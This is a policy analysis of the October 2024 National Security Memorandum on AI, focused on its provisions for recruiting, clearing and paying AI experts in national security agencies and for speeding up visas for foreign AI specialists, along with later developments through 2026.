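# The October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI: its provisions on hiring and visas for AI experts

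## What the memorandum was and the civilian hiring drive it built on

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) was a directive on artificial intelligence that President Joe Biden signed on October 24, 2024. In it Biden told the US defense and intelligence agencies, along with the departments of State, Energy, Homeland Security and others, how to adopt AI for national security work, manage its risks, and help the United States stay ahead in developing it. Under the memorandum, agencies had to revise how they recruited and kept AI experts, and officials had to look for ways to speed up visas for foreign specialists. President Donald Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum on June 5, 2026.

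Biden had called for the memorandum in section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, his October 30, 2023 order on AI. White House staff had 270 days to submit a draft, until late July 2024, about three months before he signed the memorandum. The draft had to cover military and intelligence uses of AI, the management of their risks, and the threat from adversaries' AI. Section 4.8 did not require anything on hiring or visas, so the talent provisions appear to be the drafters' own addition.

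The concern behind the hiring provisions predated the memorandum. During his first term, Trump signed the law that created the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary panel of experts. In its 2021 final report, the commission stressed that the national security agencies needed to recruit and retain people who understood the technology. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, a legal analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Zach Shaw (2025) calls the commission's study the most significant the government had done on AI and national security. Because of this history, Shaw expected the hiring provisions to outlast Biden's presidency.

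### What a national security memorandum can do

A national security memorandum is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can require the Pentagon to rewrite its hiring policy by a given date, but it cannot appropriate money or change federal pay and hiring laws, because those powers belong to Congress. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) therefore tells agencies to carry it out within existing law and "subject to the availability of appropriations", and it gives nobody a right to sue if they fail to do so. On hiring, Biden told agencies to use "all available authorities", which means powers they already held. The memorandum, issued on October 24, 2024, gave them no new money for AI posts.

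A president can withdraw a predecessor's memorandum. Shaw wrote in January 2025 that Trump could rescind all or part of this one through a new memorandum or executive order, or informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out some provisions. Congress has no say in any of these options. An informal instruction need not leave a public record, so it may be hard to trace what happened to the memorandum.

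Shaw counted more than 80 compulsory assignments to agencies in the memorandum, and found it more than twice as long as any other Biden-era national security memorandum except one on critical infrastructure. Most of the assignments deal with testing AI models, building computing facilities, countering foreign espionage, buying AI systems and limiting their use, rather than with staffing. Talent comes up in three places: a subsection on foreign experts and the AI labor market, another on hiring and training in the national security agencies, and an order to set up a Talent Committee to write common hiring procedures. The memorandum also has a classified annex, so the public text may not include every provision.

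### The AI talent surge

When Biden signed the memorandum, the government was already a year into an "AI talent surge", a hiring drive aimed mainly at civilian agencies and started by Section 10.2 of Executive Order 14110. The order gave the White House science policy and budget offices 45 days to decide which work most needed AI staff and what kinds of people to look for. It gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, 60 days to review whether agencies needed quicker ways to hire, 90 to organize a joint recruitment round, and 120 to issue guidance on pay.

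A new AI and Technology Talent Task Force ran the effort. According to GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, the group first met on November 17, 2023, then met weekly until it switched to monthly meetings in February 2024. The White House deputy chief of staff for policy convened it with the science and budget offices. Its members came from OPM, the technology arm of the General Services Administration, the White House personnel office, and the councils of agencies' personnel chiefs, chief data officers and chief AI officers. The order reserved no seat for the Department of Defense or any intelligence agency, so they were represented at most indirectly, through the council of chief AI officers. NSM-25 later addressed this by directing the Talent Committee to send a member to the task force.

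The Task Force and OPM relied on a few hiring tools, most of which existed before the surge. These tools change the default process for federal civilian jobs. Most of those jobs are in the "competitive service", where an agency advertises a post, scores and ranks the applicants, and gives preference to veterans. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*, this usually takes about 100 days.

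Under direct-hire authority, an agency must still advertise the job, but it can then appoint any qualified applicant without scoring and ranking, veterans' preference, or the "rule of three", which limits a manager to the three top-ranked candidates, according to OPM's *Direct Hire Authority*. OPM can grant the authority only where it finds a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need. It made that finding for AI on December 29, 2023, in *Government-wide Hiring Authorities for Advancing Federal Government Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). The grant covers computer scientists, computer engineers, information technology specialists, program analysts and similar staff who work in AI, from the middle to the upper grades of the federal pay scale. It lasts through the end of 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner.

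The same memo also allowed temporary appointments in the "excepted service", which covers jobs outside the competitive hiring rules. Agencies could use these appointments for up to four years and adjust the required qualifications, as long as the job helped implement Executive Order 14110.

Fellowships were the third route. The U.S. Digital Corps hires people early in their careers for two years and then moves them into permanent federal jobs. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program places senior technologists in agencies as advisers for a year. The U.S. Digital Service, a White House unit, also hires senior people and sends them to fix public-facing services. These programs do their own recruiting, so agencies with little experience hiring engineers do not have to assess them.

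None of this changed pay very much. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force conceded in its April progress report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), that the government cannot match private salaries for technical jobs. OPM could remind agencies of the bonuses and special rates that the law already allowed, but to raise the limits it had to send a proposal to Congress. The Task Force's first recommendation was also that Congress provide money for AI staff. The executive order was limited by the need for Congress to act, as NSM-25 would be a year later.

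### How many people the surge brought in

The April 2024 report has the most detailed figures. The Task Force broke them down by route:

| Route | Rise in AI applicants | Hires, Oct. 30, 2023 to Mar. 31, 2024 | Planned hires, Apr. to Aug. 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Digital Service | 2,325% | 1 | 7 |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 604% | 21 | 13 |
| U.S. Digital Corps | 176% | 0 | 52 |
| Agencies' own hiring | about 200% | over 150 | no figure |
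| Total | about 288% | over 172 | over 72 |

Each percentage compares a route with its own earlier recruitment rounds, so the percentages are not strictly comparable with one another, but people were clearly interested in the jobs. The Digital Corps and the Innovation Fellows together drew more than 2,500 applications for AI-related roles in the two weeks after the order. OPM (2024) counted over 2,000 people registered for a virtual job fair for technologists in October 2024, and about 3,400 on its waiting list. A shortage of applicants does not seem to have held hiring back. The U.S. Digital Service had 507 applicants with relevant expertise and had made one hire by the end of March.

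Later totals are less detailed. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), a July 26 fact sheet, reported over 200 hires. Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* described this as nearly halfway to a goal of 500 by the end of fiscal year 2025 (September 30, 2025). That description is generous, because the Task Force had presented the 500 as additional to the people already on board, and agencies had told it they needed about 350 more beyond the 500. At the one-year mark, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported over 250 "AI practitioners" hired, and OPM repeated that figure two weeks later.

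Taken at face value, these totals imply that hiring slowed from roughly 34 people a month up to March 2024 to about 11 a month from then until October. The 72 fellowship hires planned for the summer would account for nearly all of the later increase, leaving almost nothing for the agencies' own recruitment. That may be what happened, or the two totals may count different things. The April figure covers "AI and AI-enabling" hires, while the October figure covers "AI practitioners", a term that neither fact sheet defines.

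The April category was wide because it included AI-enabling talent, meaning people who do not build AI systems but are needed to use them. The Task Force's list of roles included lawyers, privacy specialists, program managers and technical recruiters alongside data scientists and software engineers. The Task Force published a breakdown for only two of the fellowships, the Digital Corps and the Innovation Fellows. Of the 114 technologists they expected to hire in 2024, 35 were AI specialists, 51 were AI-enabling and 28 were neither. If agencies' own hiring had a similar mix, the surge's first year produced perhaps a hundred AI specialists in the narrow sense. The totals are based on numbers that agencies reported themselves, and they count arrivals without subtracting departures.

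GAO selected 13 management and talent requirements from the executive order, all due by March 2024, and found every one fully implemented. But it was checking whether officials had convened the Task Force, reviewed the hiring rules and issued the guidance, and it did not measure whether agencies ended up with the staff they needed. Tamburrino, a former chief human capital officer at the Department of Defense, told Government Executive (2024) that the hiring numbers were "interesting", but the important thing was that agencies could now hire more efficiently. That view has some merit, since hiring powers that run to 2028 could outlast one year's recruits. However, only about 30% of AI-related job announcements after the order used direct-hire authority, and the rest used another route or the slower standard process.

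### What the surge left to the national security agencies

Formally, the surge covered the whole federal government. The White House had exempted national security systems from the executive order's rules on how agencies use AI, leaving those systems to the coming memorandum, but it made no such exception for hiring. The July 2024 fact sheet credited the surge with adding staff for both national security and other missions. The clearest overlap between the surge and national security work was at the Department of Homeland Security, which used direct-hire authority to build an "AI Corps" with a target of 50 technologists and had over 30 in place by October 2024.

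In practice, the drive focused mostly on civilian work. GAO lists the White House's three priority areas as using AI in government services, building the capacity to regulate it, and supporting research and development, none of which is a defense or intelligence mission. By April 2024, more than 15 agencies had taken on at least one new AI or AI-enabling employee.

The Task Force left the Pentagon out of the 500 planned hires and noted separately that the Department of Defense meant to hire over 2,500 AI and AI-enabling people by fiscal year 2024 and over 9,000 by fiscal year 2025. Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* (2024) presents these as two successive yearly intakes, though the wording would also allow a running total. In December 2023, GAO reported that the department had not finished defining or identifying its AI workforce, had put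 nobody in charge of doing so, and had no timeline. By August 2024, the department had still not carried out GAO's recommendations. Without a settled definition of the AI workforce, the plan to hire 9,000 people is hard to check and is not directly comparable with the surge's 250.

The surge's main tool, direct-hire authority, was of almost no use to the intelligence agencies. OPM can grant it only for competitive-service jobs, while the CIA, the National Security Agency and their counterparts fill most of their civilian posts through their own excepted-service systems, which were already free of the ranking rules that slow hiring in civilian departments. The agencies' delays come more from security clearances, which the Institute for Law & AI estimates take an average new hire two to six months or longer, depending on the level of clearance and on complications such as foreign business ties.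 On clearances, the executive order only asked OPM to work with the government's vetting council to "assess mechanisms" for faster checks.

Citizenship was another obstacle to hiring, since much AI talent comes from abroad. Section 10.2 contained one order addressed only to the Pentagon. It gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to submit a report recommending how to overcome the department's difficulties in hiring certain noncitizens, how to simplify their access to classified information at defense laboratories, and when the military might enlist foreign AI experts.

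## How defense and intelligence agencies were told to hire and keep AI experts

In NSM-25, Biden addressed the defense and intelligence agencies, which the civilian hiring surge had mostly left out. Section 4.1(b) calls for updated government-wide procedures for attracting, hiring, developing and keeping AI experts and AI-enabling talent for national security work. Each agency had to revise its own policies, and a new interagency committee had to write the common procedures.

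### What each agency had to do

Section 4.1(c)(i) required the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security and the Intelligence Community to revise their hiring and retention policies, "as appropriate", to speed up the responsible use of AI. The new policies had to provide for staff in AI governance, ethics and policy as well as engineers. The Pentagon's focus had usually been narrower. *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, a paper from CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, found that the department's discussions of AI talent had centered on recruiting software developers and on its inability to compete with private employers for them.

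Agencies also had to identify the "financial, organizational, and security hurdles" to hiring, and ways around them that existing law allowed. They had to consider programs to bring in experts from industry, universities and civil society, including scholarship-for-service programs, in which the government pays for a student's education in return for a period of work. Biden also wanted them to consider placements or similar schemes to show government employees how the AI industry works. An agency could meet this part of the order by considering such programs and deciding against them.

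Agencies had to use "all available authorities", including expedited security clearances as appropriate. Government Executive's *White House memo on AI national security includes workforce training* lists direct-hire authority and Schedule A, which lets agencies appoint people outside the competitive process, among these authorities. Both were used in the civilian hiring surge and could help a department such as State or Energy, but the intelligence agencies had more to gain from faster clearances.

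Little of this was new. In its 2021 report, the National Security Commission on AI had already called for faster clearances, temporary hiring routes and part-time civilian service. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the White House with picking the right problems but says agencies had long known about them and struggled to fix them. The White House set no deadline for revising the policies; agencies were to do it during their regular legal and policy reviews.

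Under section 4.1(c)(ii), the same agencies had 120 days to identify ways to improve their employees' AI skills, in consultation with the White House budget office. These could include courses and skills-based hiring, or choosing people for what they can do rather than for their degrees. The section did not say when anyone had to be trained.

### The Coordination Group and the Talent Committee

Section 6(b) set up the machinery for joint work. The chief AI officers of 11 agencies had to form the Coordination Group, with those of the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the Intelligence Community, as co-chairs. The Coordination Group then had to establish the Talent Committee. Counting from October 24, 2024, the deadlines fell as follows:

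| Days after signing | Date | What was due |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | December 8, 2024 | Coordination Group formed |
| 90 | January 22, 2025 | Talent Committee established |
| 120 | February 21, 2025 | Training opportunities identified |
| 270 | July 21, 2025 | First agency reports to the president |

Only the first of these dates fell within Biden's term. The Talent Committee was due two days after Trump took office, although the Coordination Group was free to create it earlier.

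The Talent Committee was to consist of senior AI officials, or people they designated, from the Coordination Group agencies "that wish to participate", so an agency could stay out. The committee had no deadline for producing its hiring procedures, and the memorandum gave it no power to make agencies adopt them. OPM was not one of the Coordination Group's 11 agencies. Its closest link to the committee would have been the AI and Technology Talent Task Force, on which OPM had a seat and to which the committee had to send a representative.

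That connection was supposed to let the national security and civilian agencies compare their needs and work on shared hiring problems. It would have been useful, since both were recruiting from the same small group of people. But on January 20, 2025, two days before the Talent Committee's deadline, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had established the body the committee was meant to join.

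There appears to be no public record that the Coordination Group or the Talent Committee formed or met. This is weak evidence that they never existed, because officials who work on classified systems have little reason to announce their meetings. However, officials did publicize another interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce on AI testing, which the Department of Energy presented as part of the approach the memorandum had ordered. The intelligence agencies also had a council of chief AI officers, but The Washington Times (2024) described it in August 2024, before Biden signed the memorandum, so its existence does not show that the Coordination Group formed.

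The clearest public sign of follow-through on the workforce is ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive that Avril Haines, Biden's Director of National Intelligence, signed on January 17, three days before leaving office. Haines presented it as advancing the goals of NSM-25. Its "AI-Ready Workforce" section required the Intelligence Community's chief AI officer and its personnel chief to identify the AI skills that different jobs required, and the head of each agency to make sure that staff had them. ODNI kept the section when it amended the directive after Trump's first executive orders. The section does not cover pay, recruitment or clearance times, and the directive does not mention the Coordination Group or the Talent Committee.

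The reports that agencies had to send the president, due in July 2025 and then every year for at least five years, would have been the main check on progress. They had to detail what each agency had done under the memorandum, but they did not have to be published. Justice and Homeland Security had to revise their hiring policies but were not among the departments required to report, so only their intelligence units would have been covered, through ODNI.

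### Pay

The memorandum could do least about pay. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, federal pay scales top out at about $250,000, a fraction of what private companies offer even median AI talent. *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can't Attract & Keep It*, a 2026 article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites RAND interviews with private-sector recruiters. One recruiter said their company paid software engineers more than the law allows the government to pay anyone in the top grade of the ordinary scale or in the senior executive ranks.

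Government and private pay are closer for less specialized work. RAND's *DoD Cyber Excepted Service Labor Market Analysis* found that the Pentagon's civilian cyber staff started with higher pay than their private-sector counterparts in every role it studied, but that private pay almost always overtook theirs over time. If AI jobs followed the same pattern, the department would have more trouble keeping people than hiring them. They probably don't follow it fully, since AI experts can get much higher starting salaries than most cyber staff. Still, the RAND result is a reason to take the word "retention" in the memorandum as seriously as "hiring", because faster appointments don't help the department keep experienced employees who have better offers.

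### Clearances and citizenship

A Secret clearance takes several months on average, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025). A Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information, a category of intelligence that requires further approval, takes at least six months and often a year or more. Investigators have to interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbors, colleagues and employers. The paper concerns outside experts brought in during an emergency, when these delays matter most, but permanent recruits face the same checks.

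Agencies had several ways to shorten the wait. They could grant an interim clearance after an initial review, which experts told the institute could save several months. They could also run the suitability review alongside the security investigation, or more readily accept clearances from other agencies, a step that can now take weeks or months. None of these changes obviously needs a new law, so the memorandum could help most here. But some agencies restrict people with interim clearances so heavily that they can do little useful work, and hiring more investigators would take money that NSM-25 did not provide.

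Agencies also judge security risks by different standards, although ODNI issues common guidelines. The experts the institute interviewed said that some agencies tolerated almost no past drug use, while others disregarded use from several years before. These practices deter or exclude some technology-industry applicants, and the Talent Committee could have tried to reconcile them.

Faster processing would not have helped most foreign experts, because only US citizens can get a security clearance, though agencies can sometimes give noncitizens limited access to classified material. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Biden declared that bringing skilled noncitizens to work in the United States was a national security priority. But the hiring provisions did not change the citizenship rule, so the foreign engineers he hoped to attract would mostly have strengthened American companies and universities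 rather than the intelligence agencies.

### A Pentagon that could not count its AI staff

The Department of Defense had a more basic problem: it had not finished counting its AI staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined whether the department had defined and identified its AI workforce, and whether it had plans to manage it. GAO compared the department's strategies and workforce plans, reviewed the relevant laws and guidance, and interviewed officials.

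The Pentagon normally identifies a workforce by agreeing on a definition and then coding people and posts in its personnel databases. For AI, it had described the work roles and identified some occupations that involve AI work, such as computer scientist, but it still had to enter the codes, develop a qualification program and update the workforce guidance. GAO concluded that the department could not properly assess its AI staff or forecast how many it would need, because nobody was in charge of these steps and there was no timetable. The department's personnel plan also did not match its overall strategy on AI staffing, and its documents used different terms for the same people.

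GAO made three recommendations to the department: assign responsibility for the remaining steps, set a timetable, and align its plans. The department partially agreed. In August 2024 it sent GAO a plan to code the AI work roles by September 2026 and finish assigning responsibility by the end of March 2027. It said it would need more money to fully carry out the timetable. It had also revised its personnel plan to include pilot projects for hiring AI staff, with measures such as time to hire. As of September 2025, GAO still listed the first two recommendations as open and the third as partially addressed, and the department had sent it nothing further.

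The September 2026 date has now passed. A few months earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation reported that the department still had no comprehensive data on which AI specialists were leaving or why. Each military service was building its own AI career tracks, and there was no department-wide way to move people to where they were most needed.

This made the hiring order hard to carry out and even harder to check. An agency can identify legal or financial obstacles without knowing exactly how many AI experts it employs, but it can't tell whether its new policies have reduced the shortage. A commentary published by Federal News Network noted a similar gap in the civilian drive, where the Task Force had not defined a formal data and AI workforce. The Talent Committee would have had to define an AI job before it could standardize how agencies filled one.

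### One engineer's application

Nora, an invented applicant, is a machine-learning engineer who applies to an intelligence agency in late 2024. She is a US citizen with no advanced degree. Her employer, an AI company, pays her partly in stock, and she used marijuana two years before applying, in a state where it was legal.

An AI expert without a degree first has to get an agency to recognize her ability. The Institute for Law & AI found that federal hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to assess AI researchers, and without a degree to consider, they have one less measure to use. NSM-25 could help here. An agency could test her skills directly or have its own engineers interview her, and it would need nothing from Congress except perhaps money for more recruiters.

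When the agency makes Nora an offer, it can use the bonuses and special pay rates it already has, up to the legal limit. If she currently earns $400,000, Congress would have to act to close the remaining gap. Her stock may also create a conflict of interest if her government work could affect the company's value. The agency might keep her out of decisions that affect the company or consider a waiver, but she may have to sell the stock.

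Suppose she accepts in January 2025 and needs a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. She would get it in July at the earliest, and more likely in early 2026 or later, according to the institute's estimates. She might be able to start months sooner if the agency uses interim clearances and gives her enough access to do the job. Her marijuana use could end the application at one agency and make little difference at another. The memorandum gave officials a reason to deal with both problems, but they could also decide that the existing procedure was appropriate.

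Biden asked agencies to consider programs for attracting people from industry. Nora might prefer to keep her job at an AI company and work for the government for a year. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act offers one of the more convenient ways to borrow outside staff, letting agencies share the cost with universities and some other organizations, but it excludes for-profit companies. Congress would have to change the law to include them. The agency could instead appoint Nora as a temporary expert or consultant, but she could not then do work that its regular employees already do.

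### How much to leave to the agencies

The words "as appropriate" qualify both the order to revise hiring policies and the order to use expedited clearances. There is a good case for this leeway, since the State Department and the CIA hire under different rules and need different people, and a single remedy would have suited one of them badly. Faster vetting also carries a risk, because an engineer with access to classified AI systems could do a lot of damage. Biden warned in the same memorandum that foreign competitors had used insiders to get at American research.

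But agencies could decide whether to change their policies as well as how. Because the order set no deadline, an agency could leave its policies unchanged for years without clearly disobeying. The past failures that CSIS pointed out make this more worrying, since the agencies already knew what was wrong. Biden could have set a date for agencies to send the White House their lists of hurdles and proposed remedies, while still letting each agency choose its own remedies.

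President Biden took a similar approach to the purchase of AI systems. The Department of Defense and ODNI had 30 days to set up a working group on procurement. The group had until May 22, 2025, 210 days after the memorandum, to send written recommendations to the council that oversees federal purchasing rules. The council could still decide which changes to propose.

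## How visa processing for AI specialists was to be speeded up, and what happened

In section 3.1(b) of NSM-25, Biden declared that bringing in skilled noncitizens was a national security priority. The declaration concerned the whole American AI industry rather than the government's own staff. The White House argued that the industry rests "in substantial part" on scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs who moved to the United States, and that the country had to keep attracting such people as well as training its own.

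### What section 3.1(c) required

Biden told the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security to use "all available legal authorities" to help bring in people whose skills would make the country more competitive in AI and related fields, such as semiconductor design. The order had no end date and required "all appropriate vetting". State and Homeland Security run the visa system. The Defense Department issues no visas, but the law reserves a small visa category for people working on its research projects.

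Three further orders had deadlines. By January 22, 2025, the national security adviser had to convene agencies to discuss faster visa processing. By April 22, the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's in-house economists, had to analyze the AI talent market in the United States and abroad. By the same date, the director of the National Economic Council had to coordinate an assessment of the private AI industry's competitive advantages, which could include its supply of skilled workers.

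The visa order required so little that the national security adviser could have complied by holding one meeting. Agencies had to "explore actions" for faster handling of applicants who work with sensitive technologies, and "explore options" for staffing this work properly and sending fewer applicants to a security review in Washington. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, made the order sound more ambitious when he announced the memorandum. *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* (McKenzie, 2024) quotes him on "streamlining visa processing wherever we can". Sullivan also asked Congress to give more green cards (permanent residence) to foreign science and engineering graduates, which the president could not do by memorandum.

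Section 5 of Executive Order 14110 had already addressed many of the same issues, often in firmer terms. In it, Biden gave the State Department and Homeland Security 90 days to take steps to shorten processing times and provide enough visa appointments for people coming to work on, study or research AI. The State Department also had to consider letting more people renew their visas without leaving the country, and updating the list of skills that requires some exchange visitors to return home for two years. Homeland Security had 180 days to review the immigration routes for people of extraordinary ability, holders of advanced degrees and startup founders, and had to keep working on new H-1B rules. The Labor Department had to ask the public which AI and other technical occupations were short of American workers.

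Some of this produced results. In December 2024, for example, State took China and India off the skills list, so exchange visitors from those countries no longer had to go home because of the list. NSM-25's main addition was the Washington security review, which section 5 had not mentioned.

### How a security advisory opinion works

The review is usually called a security advisory opinion, though it appears in the memorandum as "secure advisory opinion". Lin, a hypothetical applicant, is a machine-learning researcher in Shanghai. An AI company in California has offered her a job and wants to bring her over on an H-1B, the main temporary visa for foreign professionals in specialized jobs.

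The company first has to deal with Homeland Security. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of that department, can award 85,000 new H-1B visas a year, not counting exempt employers such as universities. Employers register hundreds of thousands of candidates, so a lottery decides who goes further, as Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, explains. If Lin's name comes up, the company files a petition, and USCIS checks whether the job and her qualifications meet the H-1B rules. Approval doesn't give her a visa. For that she has to apply to the State Department:

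1. A consular officer in Shanghai interviews Lin about her research, her employer and her plans.
2. The officer could decide the case after routine database checks. But Lin's work may involve sensitive technology, so the officer asks Washington for an advisory opinion. Lin learns that her case is in "administrative processing", and she gets no visa for now.
3. The State Department passes her details to other agencies, which look for security concerns, such as a risk that she would send controlled technology to the Chinese military.
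4. The department gathers their answers and sends its opinion to the consulate.
5. The officer issues or refuses the visa.

Lin can do little to speed up the review, and the company can't be sure when she will start. If she had been finishing a doctorate at an American university, the company could have asked USCIS to change her status from student to worker while she stayed in the country. She would then have needed no new visa or advisory opinion until she next traveled abroad. The review therefore mostly affects people whom companies recruit from overseas and those who go home to visit their families.

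Narrowing the triggers would let consular officers decide more cases themselves. Suppose officers now refer any Chinese applicant who works on advanced machine learning, and the new criteria cover only applicants whose work has a specific military use or who have ties to certain institutions. If Lin studies machine translation and has no such ties, she would skip steps 2 to 4. Applicants who still need a review might also get answers sooner, because Washington would have fewer cases. But Lin would still need to win the H-1B lottery, and she could wait years for a green card.

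The risk is that a consular officer with little technical training would approve someone whom the agencies in Washington would have flagged. The State Department does not publish its current criteria, so it is hard to say how large this risk is or how many people would have been spared the wait. There appears to be no public record that the January 2025 meeting took place, and Sullivan left office two days before the deadline.

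### The AI Talent Report

The only known public product on talent is the Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025), which came out on January 14, 2025, three months early and six days before Biden left office. Its text doesn't mention NSM-25, but the online version links to a statement on the memorandum by Lael Brainard, Biden's national economic adviser. The report's subject also closely matches the assignment, so it was very probably the analysis Biden had ordered.

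The economists started with federal data on degrees awarded in 2022. They classified 154 of 2,320 fields of study as relevant to AI, either to software or hardware such as chips and data centers. They counted degrees rather than jobs because people with the right training can move into AI from other work. This definition of AI talent is very broad. It includes mechanical and chemical engineering, while American universities awarded only 205 doctorates in "artificial intelligence" itself that year.

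On this definition, demand has grown much faster than supply. Job postings for AI software work rose by an average of 31.7% a year from 2015 to 2022, while relevant bachelor's degrees rose by 8.2% a year and doctorates by 2.9%. The economists warned that postings and degrees are not directly comparable. Employers may also have started to list AI skills for jobs that already existed, which would exaggerate the growth in demand.

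Noncitizens earned 59% of AI-relevant doctorates in 2022, but only 11% of bachelor's degrees. The executive summary gives the doctoral share as "nearly half", which doesn't match the figures in the body. To estimate how many graduates stay, the economists used data on researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 80% of those with American doctorates worked in the United States, 7% in China and 13% elsewhere. These researchers are unusually successful, so the shares may differ for ordinary graduates.

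Surveys provide the most relevant evidence for visa policy. Among noncitizens with AI doctorates, 60% of those in the United States reported immigration difficulties, compared with 12% of those in other countries. Over half of those who had left the United States said immigration problems were relevant to their decision, though we can't infer from this how many would otherwise have stayed.

The Council of Economic Advisers set out three ways to increase the supply of AI workers: train more students, attract and keep more foreign graduates, and draw capable workers from other fields. It thought immigration policy was probably the most important tool for attracting and keeping foreign graduates, and favored "targeted immigration reform". But it proposed no particular change to visa rules and did not discuss advisory opinions, so it would have been little help to officials deciding which applicants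 needed one.

### The dispute over skilled immigration

Within a week, the visa order drew an objection in *President Biden Directs Agencies to Fast Track Immigrant Visas* (Jacobs, 2024), written for the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favors lower immigration. Jacobs argued that the United States has no general shortage of science and engineering workers. If employers were desperate, wages would be rising quickly, but census data showed that pay fell in most of these occupations between 2017 and 2022 and grew by only 0.3% a year in technology jobs. Many Americans with science and engineering degrees also work in other fields. Jacobs added that faster processing for some applicants could take money and staff away from other cases.

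The text doesn't support Jacobs's reading of the order as a plan to fast-track green cards, probably by exempting employers from labor certification, in which they must show that they tried to recruit Americans. It mentions neither green cards nor labor certification, and "administrative processing" is the State Department's term for extra checks on a visa application. The memorandum was also not addressed to the Secretary of Labor, whose department runs labor certification. Executive Order 14110 gave more reason for this worry, because the Labor Department could have used the public's answers to exempt more occupations. Jacobs was right, though, that Biden left "sensitive technologies" undefined, so the order could have reached well beyond AI.

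The wage argument is also weaker for AI than for technical work in general. The Council of Economic Advisers cited a survey in which AI professionals' salaries rose by 10 to 13% between 2021 and 2022, which looks like a shortage by Jacobs' test. The point about resources is harder to answer, since an officer who takes Lin's case first delays someone else's unless the consulate gets more staff.

Kraus argues for skilled immigration. About 72% of elite AI researchers took their first degree outside the United States, and 60% of the American companies on a *Forbes* list of promising AI startups have at least one immigrant co-founder. Kraus accepts that foreign experts may compete with some Americans for jobs, but argues that they also start companies, and that firms unable to hire them in the United States may hire abroad instead. He sees the choice as partly between a stronger AI industry and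 a larger share of AI jobs for people born in the country.

Espionage is the more serious concern for a national security memorandum. Kraus acknowledges that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal trade secrets, but would rather have AI companies improve their cybersecurity and vet their staff, perhaps with government help. He also thinks China would gain only a limited amount from copying, because it is already close behind. Better security would protect companies against insiders of any nationality. But a company can't search classified intelligence about an applicant, as government reviewers can, so its vetting doesn't fully replace an advisory opinion. This is a good reason to keep the review for well-chosen cases, but not to send every AI researcher through it.

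### Immigration policy since January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including section 5, on the day he took office. He left NSM-25 in place until June 2026, so for more than 16 months the entry of AI experts remained a national security priority on paper. In practice it was not one. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said that "no one on the AI team will be working on immigration policy", according to Kraus. The administration made several changes that affected AI researchers along with many other people:

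| Change | Latest known legal step |
|---|---|
| $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers | Unenforceable since July 24, 2026; appeal pending |
| H-1B selection weighted by wage | Final rule took effect February 27, 2026 |
| Four-year limit on student stays | Struck down November 16, 2026 |
| Gold Card | Opened to applicants in December 2025 |
| Social media checks | Extended to H-1B applicants in December 2025 |

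The fee was the most direct obstacle to hiring from abroad. Trump imposed it from September 21, 2025, in the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), arguing that employers used H-1B workers to undercut Americans' wages. It applied to new petitions for workers outside the United States, so a company would have had to pay it for Lin but not for a foreign student it hired straight from an American university. Homeland Security could make exceptions in the national interest, which could have covered AI researchers, but it appears not to have publicly exempted them as a group.

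In June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts struck down the $100,000 H-1B fee in a case brought by 20 states, ruling that it was a tax, which only Congress can levy, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). A court in Washington, D.C., had upheld the fee six months earlier. USCIS could keep collecting it until July 24, when an appeals court refused to suspend Sorokin's ruling, according to the National Law Review. NPZ Law Group's *The $100,000 H-1B Fee Is Blocked Again* reports that USCIS then said it would stop collecting the fee for now, but that Homeland Security still meant to collect it if the courts allowed.

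Trump nevertheless extended the fee for another year in September 2026. The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026) also reports a separate order for closer scrutiny of companies accused of laying off Americans while using the program. Two district courts disagree about the fee, so the Supreme Court may have to settle the matter.

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* reports the clearest effect, a 92% fall in H-1B registrations by large IT outsourcing firms. This is little evidence of how AI researchers were affected, since most of them work for other kinds of employer. The fee's effect would also be hard to separate from that of the new selection rule.

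Under that rule, a candidate at the highest of four wage levels gets four entries in the H-1B lottery, and one at the lowest level gets one. The levels are relative to pay in the same occupation, so, as Kraus points out, a mid-career event planner could have better odds than an early-career AI engineer who earns more. He cites an estimate, made when the rule was still a proposal, that it would raise the median H-1B salary by only 3%.

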